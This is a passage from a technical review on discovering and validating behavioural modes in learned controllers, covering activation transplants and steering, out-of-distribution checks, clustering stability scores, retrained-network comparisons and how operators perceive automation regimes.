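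| Policy | Original episode | Source of the target activations | Total reward before | Total reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crash | Successful landing | −115 | +241 |
| B | Endless hovering | Successful landing | −58 | +228 |
| A | Successful landing | Crash | +245 | −116 |
| B | Successful landing | Endless hovering | +233 | −79 |

The changes are large and go in both directions, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But Remman and colleagues chose policies that usually did well and sometimes failed badly, picked the episodes by hand, and report no control conditions. As controls, they could have aimed for randomly chosen activations, or directly for the lander's position, angle and speed in the target episode. If the second control had worked equally well, the activations would have added nothing to the result.

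That seems likely because neither policy has memory, so the planned actions could change the activations only by moving the lander. The replaced actions in the Mountain Car study have the same limitation. The four cases do show that hidden activations can serve as a target for planning.

### Moving only the internal state

With a recurrent policy, the analyst can run a cleaner test by changing the policy's memory while keeping the machine's state fixed. Li and colleagues did this in their maze experiment by giving agents hidden states from a settled route. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) reports a similar test on agents that periodically rewrite a summary of their past. The researchers replaced each agent's summary with one from a different task and changed nothing else. As a control, they reset the summary to its initial value.

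In a task where the agent had to find a key and then a door, agents with a transplanted summary were far more likely to head next for the place where the key had been in the other task. For the rest of the task, they also opened fewer doors than agents with a reset summary. In a counting task, agents with transplanted summaries gave the counts from the other task until they next rewrote their summaries. These are strong results because the agents made the specific mistakes expected from the transplanted summaries, whereas random damage would have produced mistakes of all kinds.

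Grant and colleagues used similar controls when they copied activations between tasks on a physical arm. The arm performed the task the activations came from in 26 of 26 trials when they were copied in one direction, and in 18 of 26 when they were copied in the other. It never performed that task without the copied activations, and did so in only one of 48 trials with random changes of the same size.

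This shows that the activations control the movement. But Grant and colleagues overwrote them at every step, in two of the last layers of the network that generates movements. This is a little like replaying the recorded commands, so it is not surprising that the arm repeated the old movement. After a change of mode, the controller should respond to new inputs by a different rule. To test this on the cart, the analyst would switch the internal state once, push the cart to several new positions, and check whether the force was now −0.1x.

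Steering makes a smaller change. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, tested it on AwareVLN, a robot navigation model that either outputs a movement directly or writes out some reasoning first. They subtracted the average activations before direct actions from the average before reasoning to get a direction d, then added it to the current activations h:

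h ← h + αd.

Without steering, the model reasoned on about 12% of steps with its usual camera but only 3% with a fisheye camera. Steering along d raised the rate on the fisheye images to 20%, 55%, 90% and 100% at α = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Random directions, used as a control, never raised it above 3%. Together, these results are good evidence that d affects the choice between the two behaviours. The researchers knew both behaviours in advance, but the same method would work for two discovered clusters.

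They also used the direction on a real robot, where the success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. This figure needs more caution because an operator switched on the steering only after the unmodified model had failed. The steered robot recovered from 59.3% of those failures, but they did not compare this with giving the unmodified model more time or another attempt.

### Internal states the controller never reaches

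All these interventions can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself, so the resulting behaviour may show how the network responds to a disturbance rather than what it does in a mode. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and notes that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. Leaving the natural range can be harmless, but it can also activate parts of the network that play no role in normal operation. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a benchmark for detecting the harmful cases, made by adding pathways to real models. These pathways have no effect when the models process the benchmark's normal inputs.

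Checking each unit separately is not enough. Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The values 1 and −1 are ordinary for each unit, but the units almost never have opposite values of that size at the same time. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where a is the altered set of activations, μ the normal average and Σ the covariance matrix. The pair (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0, and (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5.

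*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags activations with a distance above 2 by default. That threshold is far too low for a large layer. If the activations of a 64-unit layer during normal operation are Gaussian, their distance is typically about 8, so the analyst should set the threshold from recordings of normal operation.

The distance can also mislead when there really are two modes. If a unit is always near −1 in one mode and near 1 in the other, its overall average is about 0. A steering vector that moves the unit to 0 therefore gives it a distance of almost zero, although the unit is never near 0 in either mode. Measuring the distance from each mode separately, or from the nearest recorded state, avoids this mistake.

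It also helps to follow the activations after the push. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), when steered robots succeeded, their activations stayed close to those of normal successful runs throughout. When they failed, the activations kept only part of the shift or returned to the usual path of a failed run. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because successful robots receive similar observations. Still, if the internal state quickly returns to where it was, the push probably disturbed the controller without changing its mode.

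Transplanting a recorded state is usually safer than adding a vector, because the controller has been in that state before. But it may never have been in that state while receiving its current observation. For example, an autothrottle's hidden state from a normal approach might never occur together with an airspeed far below the target. The analyst should check whether similar pairs of hidden state and observation appear in the recordings, and begin with transplants between moments when the observations were nearly the same.

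## Checking stability across reruns, methods and retrained controllers

Analysts usually find a mode by running one algorithm on one set of rollouts from one trained network. Repeating the analysis with changes shows how much the result depends on each of these. Finding the same clusters again can mean four different things, depending on what the analyst changed.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a failure suggests |
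|---|---|---|
| The clustering seed | Rollouts, algorithm and controller | The algorithm gets stuck in different solutions, or several partitions fit about equally well |
| The rollouts | Algorithm and controller | There are too few data, or the clusters depend on conditions that happened to occur |
| The algorithm or encoder | Rollouts and controller | The clusters owe something to one method's assumptions, or the methods work at different time scales |
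| The training seed | Task, training recipe and analysis | Training can produce controllers with different modes |

A mode that disappears when the clustering is rerun with a new seed is the most doubtful, because neither the controller nor its behaviour has changed. A mode that disappears after retraining may still be real, since the controller in service may have it even if its replacement does not. In that case, any description of the modes applies to only one set of weights.

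It makes sense to run the checks in this order because two retrained controllers usually differ in their rollouts and clustering runs as well as their weights. A low agreement score between them means little until the analyst knows how well the results agree across repeated rollouts and clustering runs of one controller.

### Scoring the agreement

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, and cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 2 in the next. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) avoids this problem by looking at pairs of time steps. The plain Rand index, RI, is the share of pairs that two partitions treat alike, either by putting both steps in one cluster or by putting them in different clusters. The ARI corrects it for chance:

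ARI = (RI − E[RI]) / (max RI − E[RI]),

where E[RI] is the value to expect from random labels with the same cluster sizes. Identical partitions score 1. Unrelated ones score about 0, and sometimes slightly less.

For example, suppose two partitions each divide 100 time steps into two clusters of 50, and they agree on 80 steps.

| | Second partition, cluster 1 | Second partition, cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
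| First partition, cluster 1 | 40 | 10 |
| First partition, cluster 2 | 10 | 40 |

The 100 steps form 4,950 pairs. Both partitions put 1,650 of these pairs together and 1,700 apart, so RI = 3,350/4,950 ≈ 0.68. Random labels would give 0.50. The ARI is therefore (0.68 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.35 before rounding the inputs. It is well below the 80% agreement on steps because, with two equal clusters, chance alone gives about 50% agreement. The ARI would be 0.64 if the partitions agreed on 90 steps and 0.84 if they agreed on 96.

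The simplest check is to refit the model with different seeds and compare the results. *Preliminary analysis of Sus scrofa movement using Hidden Markov Models and Networks* (2025) fitted an autoregressive hidden Markov model to the movements of wild boar 20 times in this way, and the median ARI between fits was above 0.75 for most animals. The paper's conclusion that the model consistently converges on the same sequence of states slightly overstates this result. With two equally common states, an ARI of 0.75 means that about 7% of the steps change label, and a median does not show how much the worst pairs of fits disagreed.

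The ARI can also stay high when a rerun loses a rare mode. Suppose a partition of 1,000 steps has two common modes of 495 steps each and an emergency mode of 10 steps. A rerun merges the emergency mode into one of the common modes and changes nothing else. The ARI between the two partitions is still 0.98.

A separate score for each cluster catches this. The Jaccard score compares a cluster A with its best match B in the rerun:

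J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of steps in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them. The common modes score 1 and 0.98, but the emergency mode scores 10/505, or about 0.02. Averaging each cluster's score over many reruns shows which modes are stable and which are not. In the example with 100 steps, each cluster scores 40/60 ≈ 0.67.

### Resampling whole rollouts

The best way to check whether the clusters depend on the particular rollouts is to record new ones and cluster again. If that is impractical, the analyst can create altered versions of the existing data and cluster each one. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, lists several ways to alter the data, including taking random subsamples, adding noise and randomly projecting the data onto fewer dimensions. Too large a change destroys the structure the analyst is looking for, while too small a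 change makes almost any result look stable. Von Luxburg notes that the right size of change is hard to determine in practice.

Dropping single time steps from rollouts is nearly always too small a change to test stability, because neighbouring steps are so similar. If an analyst drops a random 20% of the steps, 96% of the dropped steps still have at least one immediate neighbour in the subsample, so it contains almost the same information as the original.

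Resampling whole episodes is a much better test than resampling individual steps. Suppose an analyst has ten landings of equal length and the lander hovers in only one of them. A random 80% of the steps will contain about 80% of the hovering, so the hovering cluster will come back every time. If the analyst instead leaves out two whole landings at a time, a fifth of the samples will contain no hovering, which shows that the cluster depends on a single landing. With one very long run, the analyst can leave out long blocks of time.

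Two samples may share few steps or none, so the analyst needs a way to compare their partitions. For k-means, the analyst can give each step missing from a sample the label of the nearest centre. For other algorithms, the analyst can train a classifier on the labelled steps and apply it to the rest, though von Luxburg cautions that nobody knows exactly what bias this introduces.

Stability scores are also hard to compare between different numbers of clusters. Measured instability tends to rise with the number of clusters even in data without any clusters, so choosing the most stable number favours small numbers. A common correction divides the instability by its value on reference data without clusters. In von Luxburg's experience, this often made no difference. For a controller, the natural reference is data from the simulated controller that cannot switch modes.

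### A cloud that always splits the same way

Even a partition that passes all these checks may be arbitrary. For example, data spread evenly over a rectangle 10 units long and 1 unit wide have no clusters, but an analyst can still use k-means to divide them in two. Cutting the rectangle across the middle reduces the within-cluster variance from about 8.42 to 2.17, while cutting it lengthwise reduces it only to about 8.35. Every large sample therefore gives almost the same crosswise cut, and the ARI between samples is close to 1.

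If the data fill a square instead, the two cuts are equally good. Random variation in the sample determines which one is chosen, and the ARI between a horizontal and a vertical cut is about 0. The clustering therefore looks stable only for the rectangle, even though the square has the same number of clusters.

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved a general version of this in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006). Their theorem covers algorithms that minimise an objective, such as the squared distance to the nearest centre, and that approach the true minimum as the data increase. If one partition is uniquely best for the whole population, such an algorithm becomes perfectly stable, because with enough data the partition from each sample lies close to the best one, and so the partitions from any two samples lie close to each other. The best partition need not follow real gaps in the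 data. For example, k-means is stable for every number of clusters on an evenly filled interval, which has no gaps.

Another of their examples has two separate, evenly filled blocks with equal amounts of data. With three clusters, k-means has to split one of the blocks, and the result is unstable because splitting either one fits the data equally well. Moving a little of the data from one block to the other makes the result stable, since k-means now always splits the block with more data, but three is still the wrong number of clusters.

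The theorem assumes unlimited data and an algorithm that always finds the best solution, and von Luxburg was later more optimistic about practical cases. With finite data, the boundaries between clusters shift from sample to sample, and more points change cluster when a boundary runs through a dense region. Asking for too many clusters therefore tends to make the partition unstable, because some boundary has to cut through a real cluster, but asking for too few often doesn't. This makes instability a good reason to reject a partition, even though stability is only weak evidence that a partition is right.

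Controller recordings are often long and thin, like the rectangle. A lander that follows one rule from 100 metres down to the ground will give "high" and "low" clusters on every rerun. The simulated controller without switching would also give these clusters, with about the same ARI, so an analyst could tell that their stability is not evidence of modes.

### Other algorithms and encoders

Agreement between methods with different assumptions is less likely to be accidental, but disagreement is harder to interpret. Suppose one algorithm divides 1,000 steps into two modes of 500 steps, and another divides each mode into five phases of 100 steps. The partitions don't contradict each other, because no phase crosses the border between the modes, yet their ARI is only 0.20.

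When two partitions have different numbers of clusters, measuring how much of each fine cluster falls inside a single coarse one, and checking whether the coarse boundaries reappear among the fine ones, is more informative. By that standard, the Mountain Car partitions with 17 and 42 clusters agree better than one would expect from their cluster counts. The two HalfCheetah analyses cannot be compared this way because they used different recordings.

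Researchers who study animals have made such comparisons. *Keypoint-MoSeq* (2024) introduces a version of MoSeq that works from the positions of body parts in video, and compares it with three other methods on the same recordings of mice. This version's states had a median duration of about 400 milliseconds, compared with medians of 33 to 100 milliseconds for VAME, B-SOiD and MotionMapper. The other three methods' switches between states also lined up poorly with abrupt changes in the animals' movement. Changing the time windows, numbers of states and preprocessing did not remove the difference.

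Keypoint-MoSeq's developers made this comparison themselves, and a hidden Markov model that favours staying in the same state will produce longer states. The match with abrupt changes in the movement is better evidence for the method than the length of its states. The main lesson for controllers is that four reasonable methods, given the same data, can disagree by a factor of 4 to 12 about how long a behaviour lasts. Anyone who reports a mode's dwell time from a single method should expect it to depend heavily on which method they chose.

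*Evaluation of unsupervised learning algorithms for the classification of behavior* (2025) found that four such tools performed about equally well overall but picked out different kinds of behaviour. B-SOiD and BFA were good at simple, distinct behaviours such as rearing or sniffing, while VAME and keypoint-MoSeq were better at sequences of movement. The earlier comparison of durations separated VAME from keypoint-MoSeq, so which methods look similar depends on what one measures.

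### Reproducing a published set of clusters

In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) clustered an agent's training trajectories, then retrained the agent without each cluster in turn to see which clusters influenced a decision. They reported that the clusters corresponded to recognisable behaviours. The clusters are drawn from training data rather than the finished controller's rollouts, but the same questions about stability apply.

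Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce this work. The original researchers gave them part of the code for Grid-World, a small maze with a goal and a hazard, but they had to write the code for the other environments themselves.

| Environment | Code | Behaviours recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-World | Partly the original | All three |
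| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Rewritten | One of three |
| HalfCheetah | Rewritten | None |

The three behaviours in Grid-World were reaching the goal in the top right corner, travelling to the goal from the middle of the grid, and falling into lava. Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted a behaviour as recovered if more than 90% of the trajectories in at least one cluster showed it. The cluster numbers differed from the original ones, as one would expect.

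They found the same three behaviours when they replaced XMeans, a version of k-means that chooses the number of clusters, with DBSCAN, and when they used 250 trajectories instead of 60. DBSCAN gave fewer clusters with less overlap. Replacing the encoder with a transformer trained on trajectories, or with the language model BERT, also gave similar behaviours. They did not report an adjusted Rand index, so it isn't clear how many individual trajectories changed cluster.

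This is a good result, but it was easy to get. The data included the reward at each step, and falling into lava is the only way to receive −1, so almost any encoder that keeps the rewards will separate those trajectories. The researchers also knew which three behaviours to look for.

A fourth pattern, that all the members of a cluster had the same length, held under both XMeans and DBSCAN with 60 trajectories but not with 250. An analyst who had only compared algorithms on the smaller set would have accepted it, which is a good reason to collect more data as well as try more methods.

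In Seaquest, one cluster was clearly linked to refilling the submarine's oxygen. The link to the other two behaviours was unclear, though an appendix associates two clusters with the submarine exploding. In HalfCheetah, the researchers found the observations too complex to tell what the clusters meant.

It is unclear how much these failures count against the original clusters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a newer version of Seaquest with more available actions and possibly a different difficulty level. Their 717 trajectories gave about 24,000 shorter pieces, more than the original plot seems to show, so the original researchers may have combined the data differently. Because the data, game and code all differed, nobody can tell which caused the mismatch. In HalfCheetah, failing to recognise a behaviour in a cluster does not show that the cluster has none. The missing code still weakens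 the original claim, because a result that others can recover only with the original code has had little independent testing.

Even in Grid-World, the clusters changed from run to run because the original code did not fix its seeds properly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore sometimes needed several attempts to reproduce an example of a decision and the trajectories used to explain it. The broad behaviours were more stable than the explanations of particular decisions.

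They also repeated a small test with people, doubling the number of participants from 10 to 20. For each of two positions in the grid, participants saw the agent's action and four trajectories. Two trajectories came from the cluster to which the method attributed the action, one came from another cluster, and one was random. When asked which trajectory best explained the action, participants chose one of the first two about 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Participants correctly identified both of those trajectories in about 63% of cases.

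The first figure corresponds to 29 of 40 answers, which is probably better than chance. But the test covered only two positions in one small maze, and most participants had studied mathematics, computer science or engineering. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concluded that they lacked enough evidence to support the original claim. The test also measured only whether people could connect trajectories to an action, not whether they would have divided the behaviour into the same clusters.

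### Comparing retrained controllers

The ARI needs two sets of labels for the same time steps, so it cannot be applied directly to the separate rollouts of an original and a retrained controller. Their hidden activations are not directly comparable either, because unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in the other. Clustering the activations of both networks together would probably just group them by network.

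To solve this, the analyst runs every network on the same test inputs, which are sequences of observations ideally collected from every version of the controller. Each step then gets one label from each network's own clusters, and the ARI measures how well the labels agree. A table of overlaps, like the one for the 100 steps above, shows which clusters correspond. The analyst can pair clusters to maximise the total overlap, and leave a cluster unpaired if its best match is poor.

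With a recurrent policy, each sequence has to start at the beginning of an episode so that the hidden state can build up. Even then, the observations result from another controller's actions and may put the network in hidden states it would never reach by itself. This is a likely reason if two controllers agree much less on sequences recorded from another controller than on their own.

It helps to measure the difference in actions on the same inputs. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the disagreement between two trained policies as

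E[D(πᵢ(· | s), πⱼ(· | s))],

the average difference D between their action probabilities over a reference set of states. If two controllers act almost identically but their clusters have a low ARI, the clusters probably reflect internal differences that make no difference to an operator. The choice of reference states matters, and the paper acknowledges that two training algorithms may end up with different ones because their policies visit different states.

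Sharing an encoder removes another source of variation, so labels can look stable across seeds partly because the encoder never changes. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) trained simple controllers with eight seeds and turned their observations into symbols with an encoder that stayed frozen during training. The paper also notes that its uncertainty intervals cover variation between episodes, not between seeds. Even a thousand episodes from one network would not show how much results vary between networks.

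The analyst also needs to know how much one controller varies between tests. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) measured both this variation and the variation between retrained networks for several policies on a low-cost robot arm. For ACT, networks trained with different seeds on the same amount of data differed no more than repeated tests of one network would. SmolVLA networks differed by more than this, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. The paper suggests that some had learned more of the idle period at the start of the demonstrations. An analyst might therefore find a large "waiting" mode in one SmolVLA network and almost none in another trained with the same data and recipe.

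### How much retrained networks vary

The best evidence on hidden states comes from recurrent networks trained on small tasks from neuroscience. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks for their 2019 paper *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They used 30 seeds for every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation.

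One task was to remember the last value, +1 or −1, on each of three inputs. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each possible combination of remembered values. These are close to modes in the strict sense because, without new input, the network's output depends on which fixed point it is in.

The researchers first gave the networks the same inputs and measured how well a linear transformation could align their hidden states. The networks fell into groups by architecture and activation function. The researchers then drew a graph for each network by starting it slightly away from each fixed point 100 times and recording where it ended up. These graphs were much more alike. The networks mostly had the same memories with the same routes between them, although the memories were arranged differently in state space.

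This suggests that the number of modes and the transitions between them are more likely to survive retraining than the shape or position of the clusters. In another task, the first measure rated trained and untrained networks with the same activation function as more alike than trained networks with different activation functions. High similarity between hidden states therefore doesn't prove that two networks work in the same way.

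The graphs could be compared only if they had equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded networks without the most common number. These were fewer than 10% of the total, but they were the clearest cases of disagreement.

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) later found more variety among trained networks, which behaved in many different ways but relied on only a handful of internal mechanisms. An average ARI can hide families of networks that share a mechanism. If ten controllers fall into two families of five, with an ARI of 0.9 within a family and 0.1 between families, the average over all pairs is about 0.46. That looks like mediocre agreement everywhere, even though each family is very consistent. Reporting the ARI for every pair avoids this misreading.

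In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what makes retrained networks more or less alike. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 seeds for each condition, and stopped training at similar levels of error. They compared the networks' weights, internal dynamics and errors on trials longer than those in training.

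| Change | Internal dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty that simplifies the weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning means that training reshapes the network's features, so the network doesn't just rely on the random ones it started with. The result for larger networks holds when the strength of feature learning stays the same as network size increases. Otherwise, a larger network may rely more on its random starting features, which can make its dynamics less consistent.

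The first row is encouraging for controllers, because a demanding task leaves fewer ways to solve it. But the second row shows that networks can have very similar dynamics in familiar conditions and still diverge in unfamiliar ones. Two controllers may therefore share all their modes in normal operation and differ in the situations where an operator most needs to know the mode, so the shared test inputs should include such situations.

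Retrained networks may also agree more because of how they were trained than because of what the task requires. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity that a linear function could predict from the earlier networks' activity. These networks solved the tasks without using fixed points to hold information, and they sometimes did better in difficult new conditions. A supervisor who sees the same modes in ten retrained controllers therefore can't assume that those modes would appear under a different training method.

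Some parts of a solution may be more stable than others, which is another reason to score each cluster separately. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to switch between rhythms developed several internal structures for the same task, but the group of units that produced the slow theta rhythm stayed largely independent of the rest across training runs.

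A controller's actions affect its next input, whereas in most of these tasks the network's output does not. Small differences between two controllers can therefore grow over a rollout, so retrained controllers may well vary more than these networks.

There is little direct evidence about controllers. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) look for modes in a frozen robot policy that turns random noise into actions. They train a second network to choose the noise according to a code, with a reward like DIAYN's for making the codes distinguishable. Repeating this search with new seeds would retrain only the second network. Agreement between the runs would therefore suggest that the search finds the same modes in that one policy, but it wouldn't show whether another policy trained on the same demonstrations has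 them.

In *Hidden organization of trajectories*, Li, Gepshtein and colleagues retrained the controllers themselves, using a new random seed for each run. They trained pairs of simulated agents to collect targets and reach an exit, and described each pair by how much ground it covered, how much the two paths overlapped and how far apart the agents stayed. They then clustered the pairs and tested stability by computing the ARI between clusterings of random 80% subsets.

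The clusters are therefore types of trained pair, such as pairs that divide the task and pairs that divide the territory, not modes within one controller. The study excluded runs whose reward never levelled off. For one layout of targets, both standard criteria favoured three clusters, but the researchers chose four to keep task division and territory division separate.

No policy study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have retrained the whole controller with several seeds, found the modes of each version separately, and reported the ARI between them on shared inputs.

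## Comparing discovered modes with the regimes operators perceive

A set of modes can recur in every rerun and still differ from the categories an operator has in mind. Comparing the two requires a different kind of data, because the rollouts don't contain the operator's categories and most operators have never written them down. These categories also depend a good deal on which situations the operator has encountered.

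### How pilots simplify an autopilot

In the 1990s Sarter and Woods found that highly qualified pilots had clear gaps in their understanding of cockpit automation. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, tried to work out why those gaps occur where they do. Javaux listed 44 rules by which four modes of the Boeing 737's autopilot start, stop and replace one another, and estimated that the whole autopilot has more than a hundred. The operations manual was incomplete and sometimes wrong, so Javaux needed a maintenance manual, interviews and simulator sessions to finish the list.

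Javaux proposed that pilots tend to forget a condition in such rules if it is nearly always true when they use the rule. For example, pressing the altitude-hold switch normally keeps the aircraft at its current altitude, but it does nothing while the autopilot is following the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Pilots level off several times on a normal flight but rarely try to do so while following the beam, so they remember only "press the switch to hold altitude". When the exception comes up, they press the switch repeatedly without success.

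Pilots also generalise from similar rules. In several climbing modes, the autopilot levels the aircraft off at the selected altitude. The go-around mode, used after an abandoned landing, does this only if the stabiliser trim is in a suitable position and the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the climb began. Both conditions usually hold and go-arounds are rare, so some pilots assume this mode follows the same rule as the others. If either condition fails, the aircraft climbs through the selected altitude.

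Javaux called these results preliminary. The estimates of how often each condition holds came from instructors, not flight records, and Javaux already knew of many of the gaps that the theory explains. The theory also predicted some errors that nobody had reported to Javaux, and instructors at the airline Sabena then confirmed them, which is stronger evidence for the theory.

The supervisor of a learned policy has no manual and has to form rules from experience alone. Someone who has watched 100 runs has a 37% chance of never having seen a condition that arises in one run in 100. If Javaux is right, operators will tend to miss rare modes and modes that differ from a common one only under an unusual input. An analyst who writes down these predictions before questioning the operators can learn more from the comparison than one who only notes mismatches afterwards.

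### When a simplified model is good enough

It is often sensible to leave details out of a model of a machine, since nobody could supervise the machine while thinking about a hundred rules. In their formal work on human-automation interaction, Degani, Heymann and colleagues consider a simplified model adequate if the operator can always tell which of the regimes relevant to the task the machine is in and anticipate the next one.

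One way to write this condition uses g(m) for the regime to which the operator assigns mode m, and δ(m, u) for the mode that follows when the operator gives input u in mode m. Two modes m and m′ can safely share a regime if

g(δ(m, u)) = g(δ(m′, u)) for every input u that the task may require.

The operator can treat two modes as one as long as no operator action, and no change that the machine makes by itself, leads from them to different regimes.

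Javaux describes a case on the 737 where this fails. While the aircraft accelerates for take-off, its autothrottle is in one mode below 64 knots and another above it. If a pilot aborts the take-off above 64 knots, pulling the thrust levers to idle also switches the autothrottle off. Below 64 knots the autothrottle stays on, and the levers move forward again if the pilot lets go of them. Pilots usually practise aborted take-offs at high speed, so they have little reason to think of take-off as two modes until the levers start to move forward on their own.

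The two modes could share a regime if no pilot ever aborted a take-off, so the condition depends on the list of inputs as well as on the machine. For a learned controller, the analyst has to draw up that list and test each input. The condition also ignores how strongly the controller responds. The cart's strong and weak centring forces both return it to the middle of the track, but an operator who expects the strong force may leave too little room. It seems safer to require similar responses as well as the same next regime.

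### How far observers agree about boundaries

Even people who watch the same recording divide it differently. Psychologists study this by asking viewers to press a key whenever they think one meaningful unit of activity has ended and another has begun. In *Measuring event segmentation*, Sasmita and Swallow (2022) tested how many viewers a researcher needs for stable results, using data from 64 people who watched excerpts from commercial films in a laboratory and 72 who watched everyday activities online, such as someone making coffee. Depending on the measure and the material, it took between 6 and 18 viewers to show reliably that the key presses reflected the film and not chance.

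Viewers can also segment at more than one level. Grinding the beans and pouring the water are small units within the larger unit of making coffee. Sasmita and Swallow asked viewers to mark the smallest and the largest units separately, and agreement became stable with fewer viewers for the smallest units. An analyst who doesn't tell operators which level to use may get phases from one operator and modes from another.

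Pauly and Schwan (2025), in *Dynamic data visualizations as events*, provide a useful example of how to measure agreement against chance. They showed 80 people 15 one-minute animated maps whose regions changed colour as the data changed. The maps had no characters and no familiar story, which makes them a little like an instrument panel. For each viewer, the researchers computed

agreement = (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min),

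where r is the correlation, second by second, between that viewer's key presses and the share of other viewers who pressed the key. The values r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest correlations possible with that number of presses.

Average agreement was 0.64 in one group and 0.61 in another, whose maps had a different time scale. Randomly timed presses scored 0.48 and 0.47, because a correlation of zero lies near the middle of the possible range. The first group therefore got only (0.64 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48), or about 31%, of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Pauly and Schwan note that this level of agreement is in line with earlier work, including averages of 0.47 to 0.69 from Sasmita and Swallow's data.

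They also compared each viewer's presses on one map with other viewers' presses on different maps. In the first group, agreement was still about 0.54. Some of the agreement above chance therefore did not depend on the map, presumably because viewers share habits such as not pressing the key in the first few seconds. Comparing operators only with random presses would overstate their shared insight into the controller.

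Viewers differed in how often they pressed the key, with an average of 11 presses per map and a standard deviation of nearly 10. One operator may likewise see three regimes where another sees a dozen, and averaging the two would describe neither. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* reports that film boundaries marked by more viewers also got higher strength ratings from a separate group, so an analyst can use the share of people who mark a boundary to measure how clear it is, without forcing a consensus.

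A boundary that all operators perceive may not be a change of mode. Ross, Slater and Easton (2024), in *Turns around periodic spatial boundaries facilitate increasing event segmentation over time*, had people watch an agent travel through a virtual maze from its own point of view, which is close to watching a controller's rollout. People marked more boundaries at turns than in corridors. But a controller that always steers towards the open space ahead would use the same rule in both places, so operators could agree perfectly about when it was "turning" and "going straight" without identifying separate modes.

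Experience affects where people put boundaries. *Shared Representations in Athletes* compared taekwondo experts with novices watching the same movement sequences. The experts' boundaries matched those of an experienced referee more often and more precisely, although the match tended to be weaker for some of the more complex sequences. Afterwards, 67% of the experts and 19% of the novices reported that they had predicted events in time. In *Segmentation of dance movement*, dancers divided a dance phrase into longer segments than non-dancers did, and the amateurs' segments grew longer still after they learned the phrase.

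*Knowledge-based intervention improves older adult recognition memory for novel activity* used videos of tai chi and dumpling making, and found that teaching older adults about an activity improved their memory of it but not their segmentation of it. A short briefing about a controller may therefore not be enough to make a newcomer segment its behaviour as an experienced operator would.

### Asking people to rate clusters

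Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, showed people the discovered clusters and asked for their opinion. They trained agents on games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically, so two screens can require the same behaviour without looking alike. In Ninja, for instance, the agent jumps from ledge to ledge until it reaches a mushroom at the far right.

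The clustering took place during training. An extra network g compressed the agent's features f(s) for each screen s to a point on a two-dimensional map, and each point got the number of the nearest of eight codes. Training minimised

L = L_RL + c (500 L_map + L_code),

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and c is a factor that rises to 1 as the agent's scores improve. L_map measures how badly the map preserves the similarities between features, and

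L_code = ‖sg(g(f(s))) − e‖²

is the squared distance from a point to its nearest code e. Because sg holds the point fixed, this term moves the codes towards the points and not the other way round. The policy also received the code number k as an input, π(a | s, k). The agents scored about as well as agents without the clustering module.

The module also reshapes the network's features, although Zhang and colleagues present the clusters as something the network forms by itself. They explain that training the two extra terms together packs features of the same cluster more closely, and that this density carries over from the map to the full feature space. Their plots suggest that the effect is large. In a t-SNE map of CoinRun, a similar game, an ordinary agent's features spread out without clear clusters, while those of an agent trained with the module formed many small, distinct ones. The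 method may well work for building a controller with readable clusters, but it can't show which clusters a finished controller already had.

Unlike a t-SNE map, this map also stays the same when the random seed changes, because g is a fixed function once training has ended and always maps the same screen to the same point. To learn whether the clusters are stable, one would have to change the training seed and compare the clusters of the resulting agents. Zhang and colleagues trained with three seeds but compared only the agents' scores.

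For the human evaluation, they cut recordings of three games into clips wherever the cluster changed, and grouped the clips by cluster. They hired 15 people, each of whom spent about an hour on two of the games, so each game had 10 evaluators. After watching the clips of a cluster, the evaluators rated two statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The evaluators rated a third statement after seeing all eight clusters of a game.

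| Statement | Jumper | FruitBot | Ninja |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clips of a cluster consistently show the same skill | 4.24 | 4.10 | 4.30 |
| The clips match the description of the skill | 4.36 | 4.16 | 4.20 |
| The skills help in understanding the game and the AI's decisions | 4.50 | 4.10 | 4.20 |

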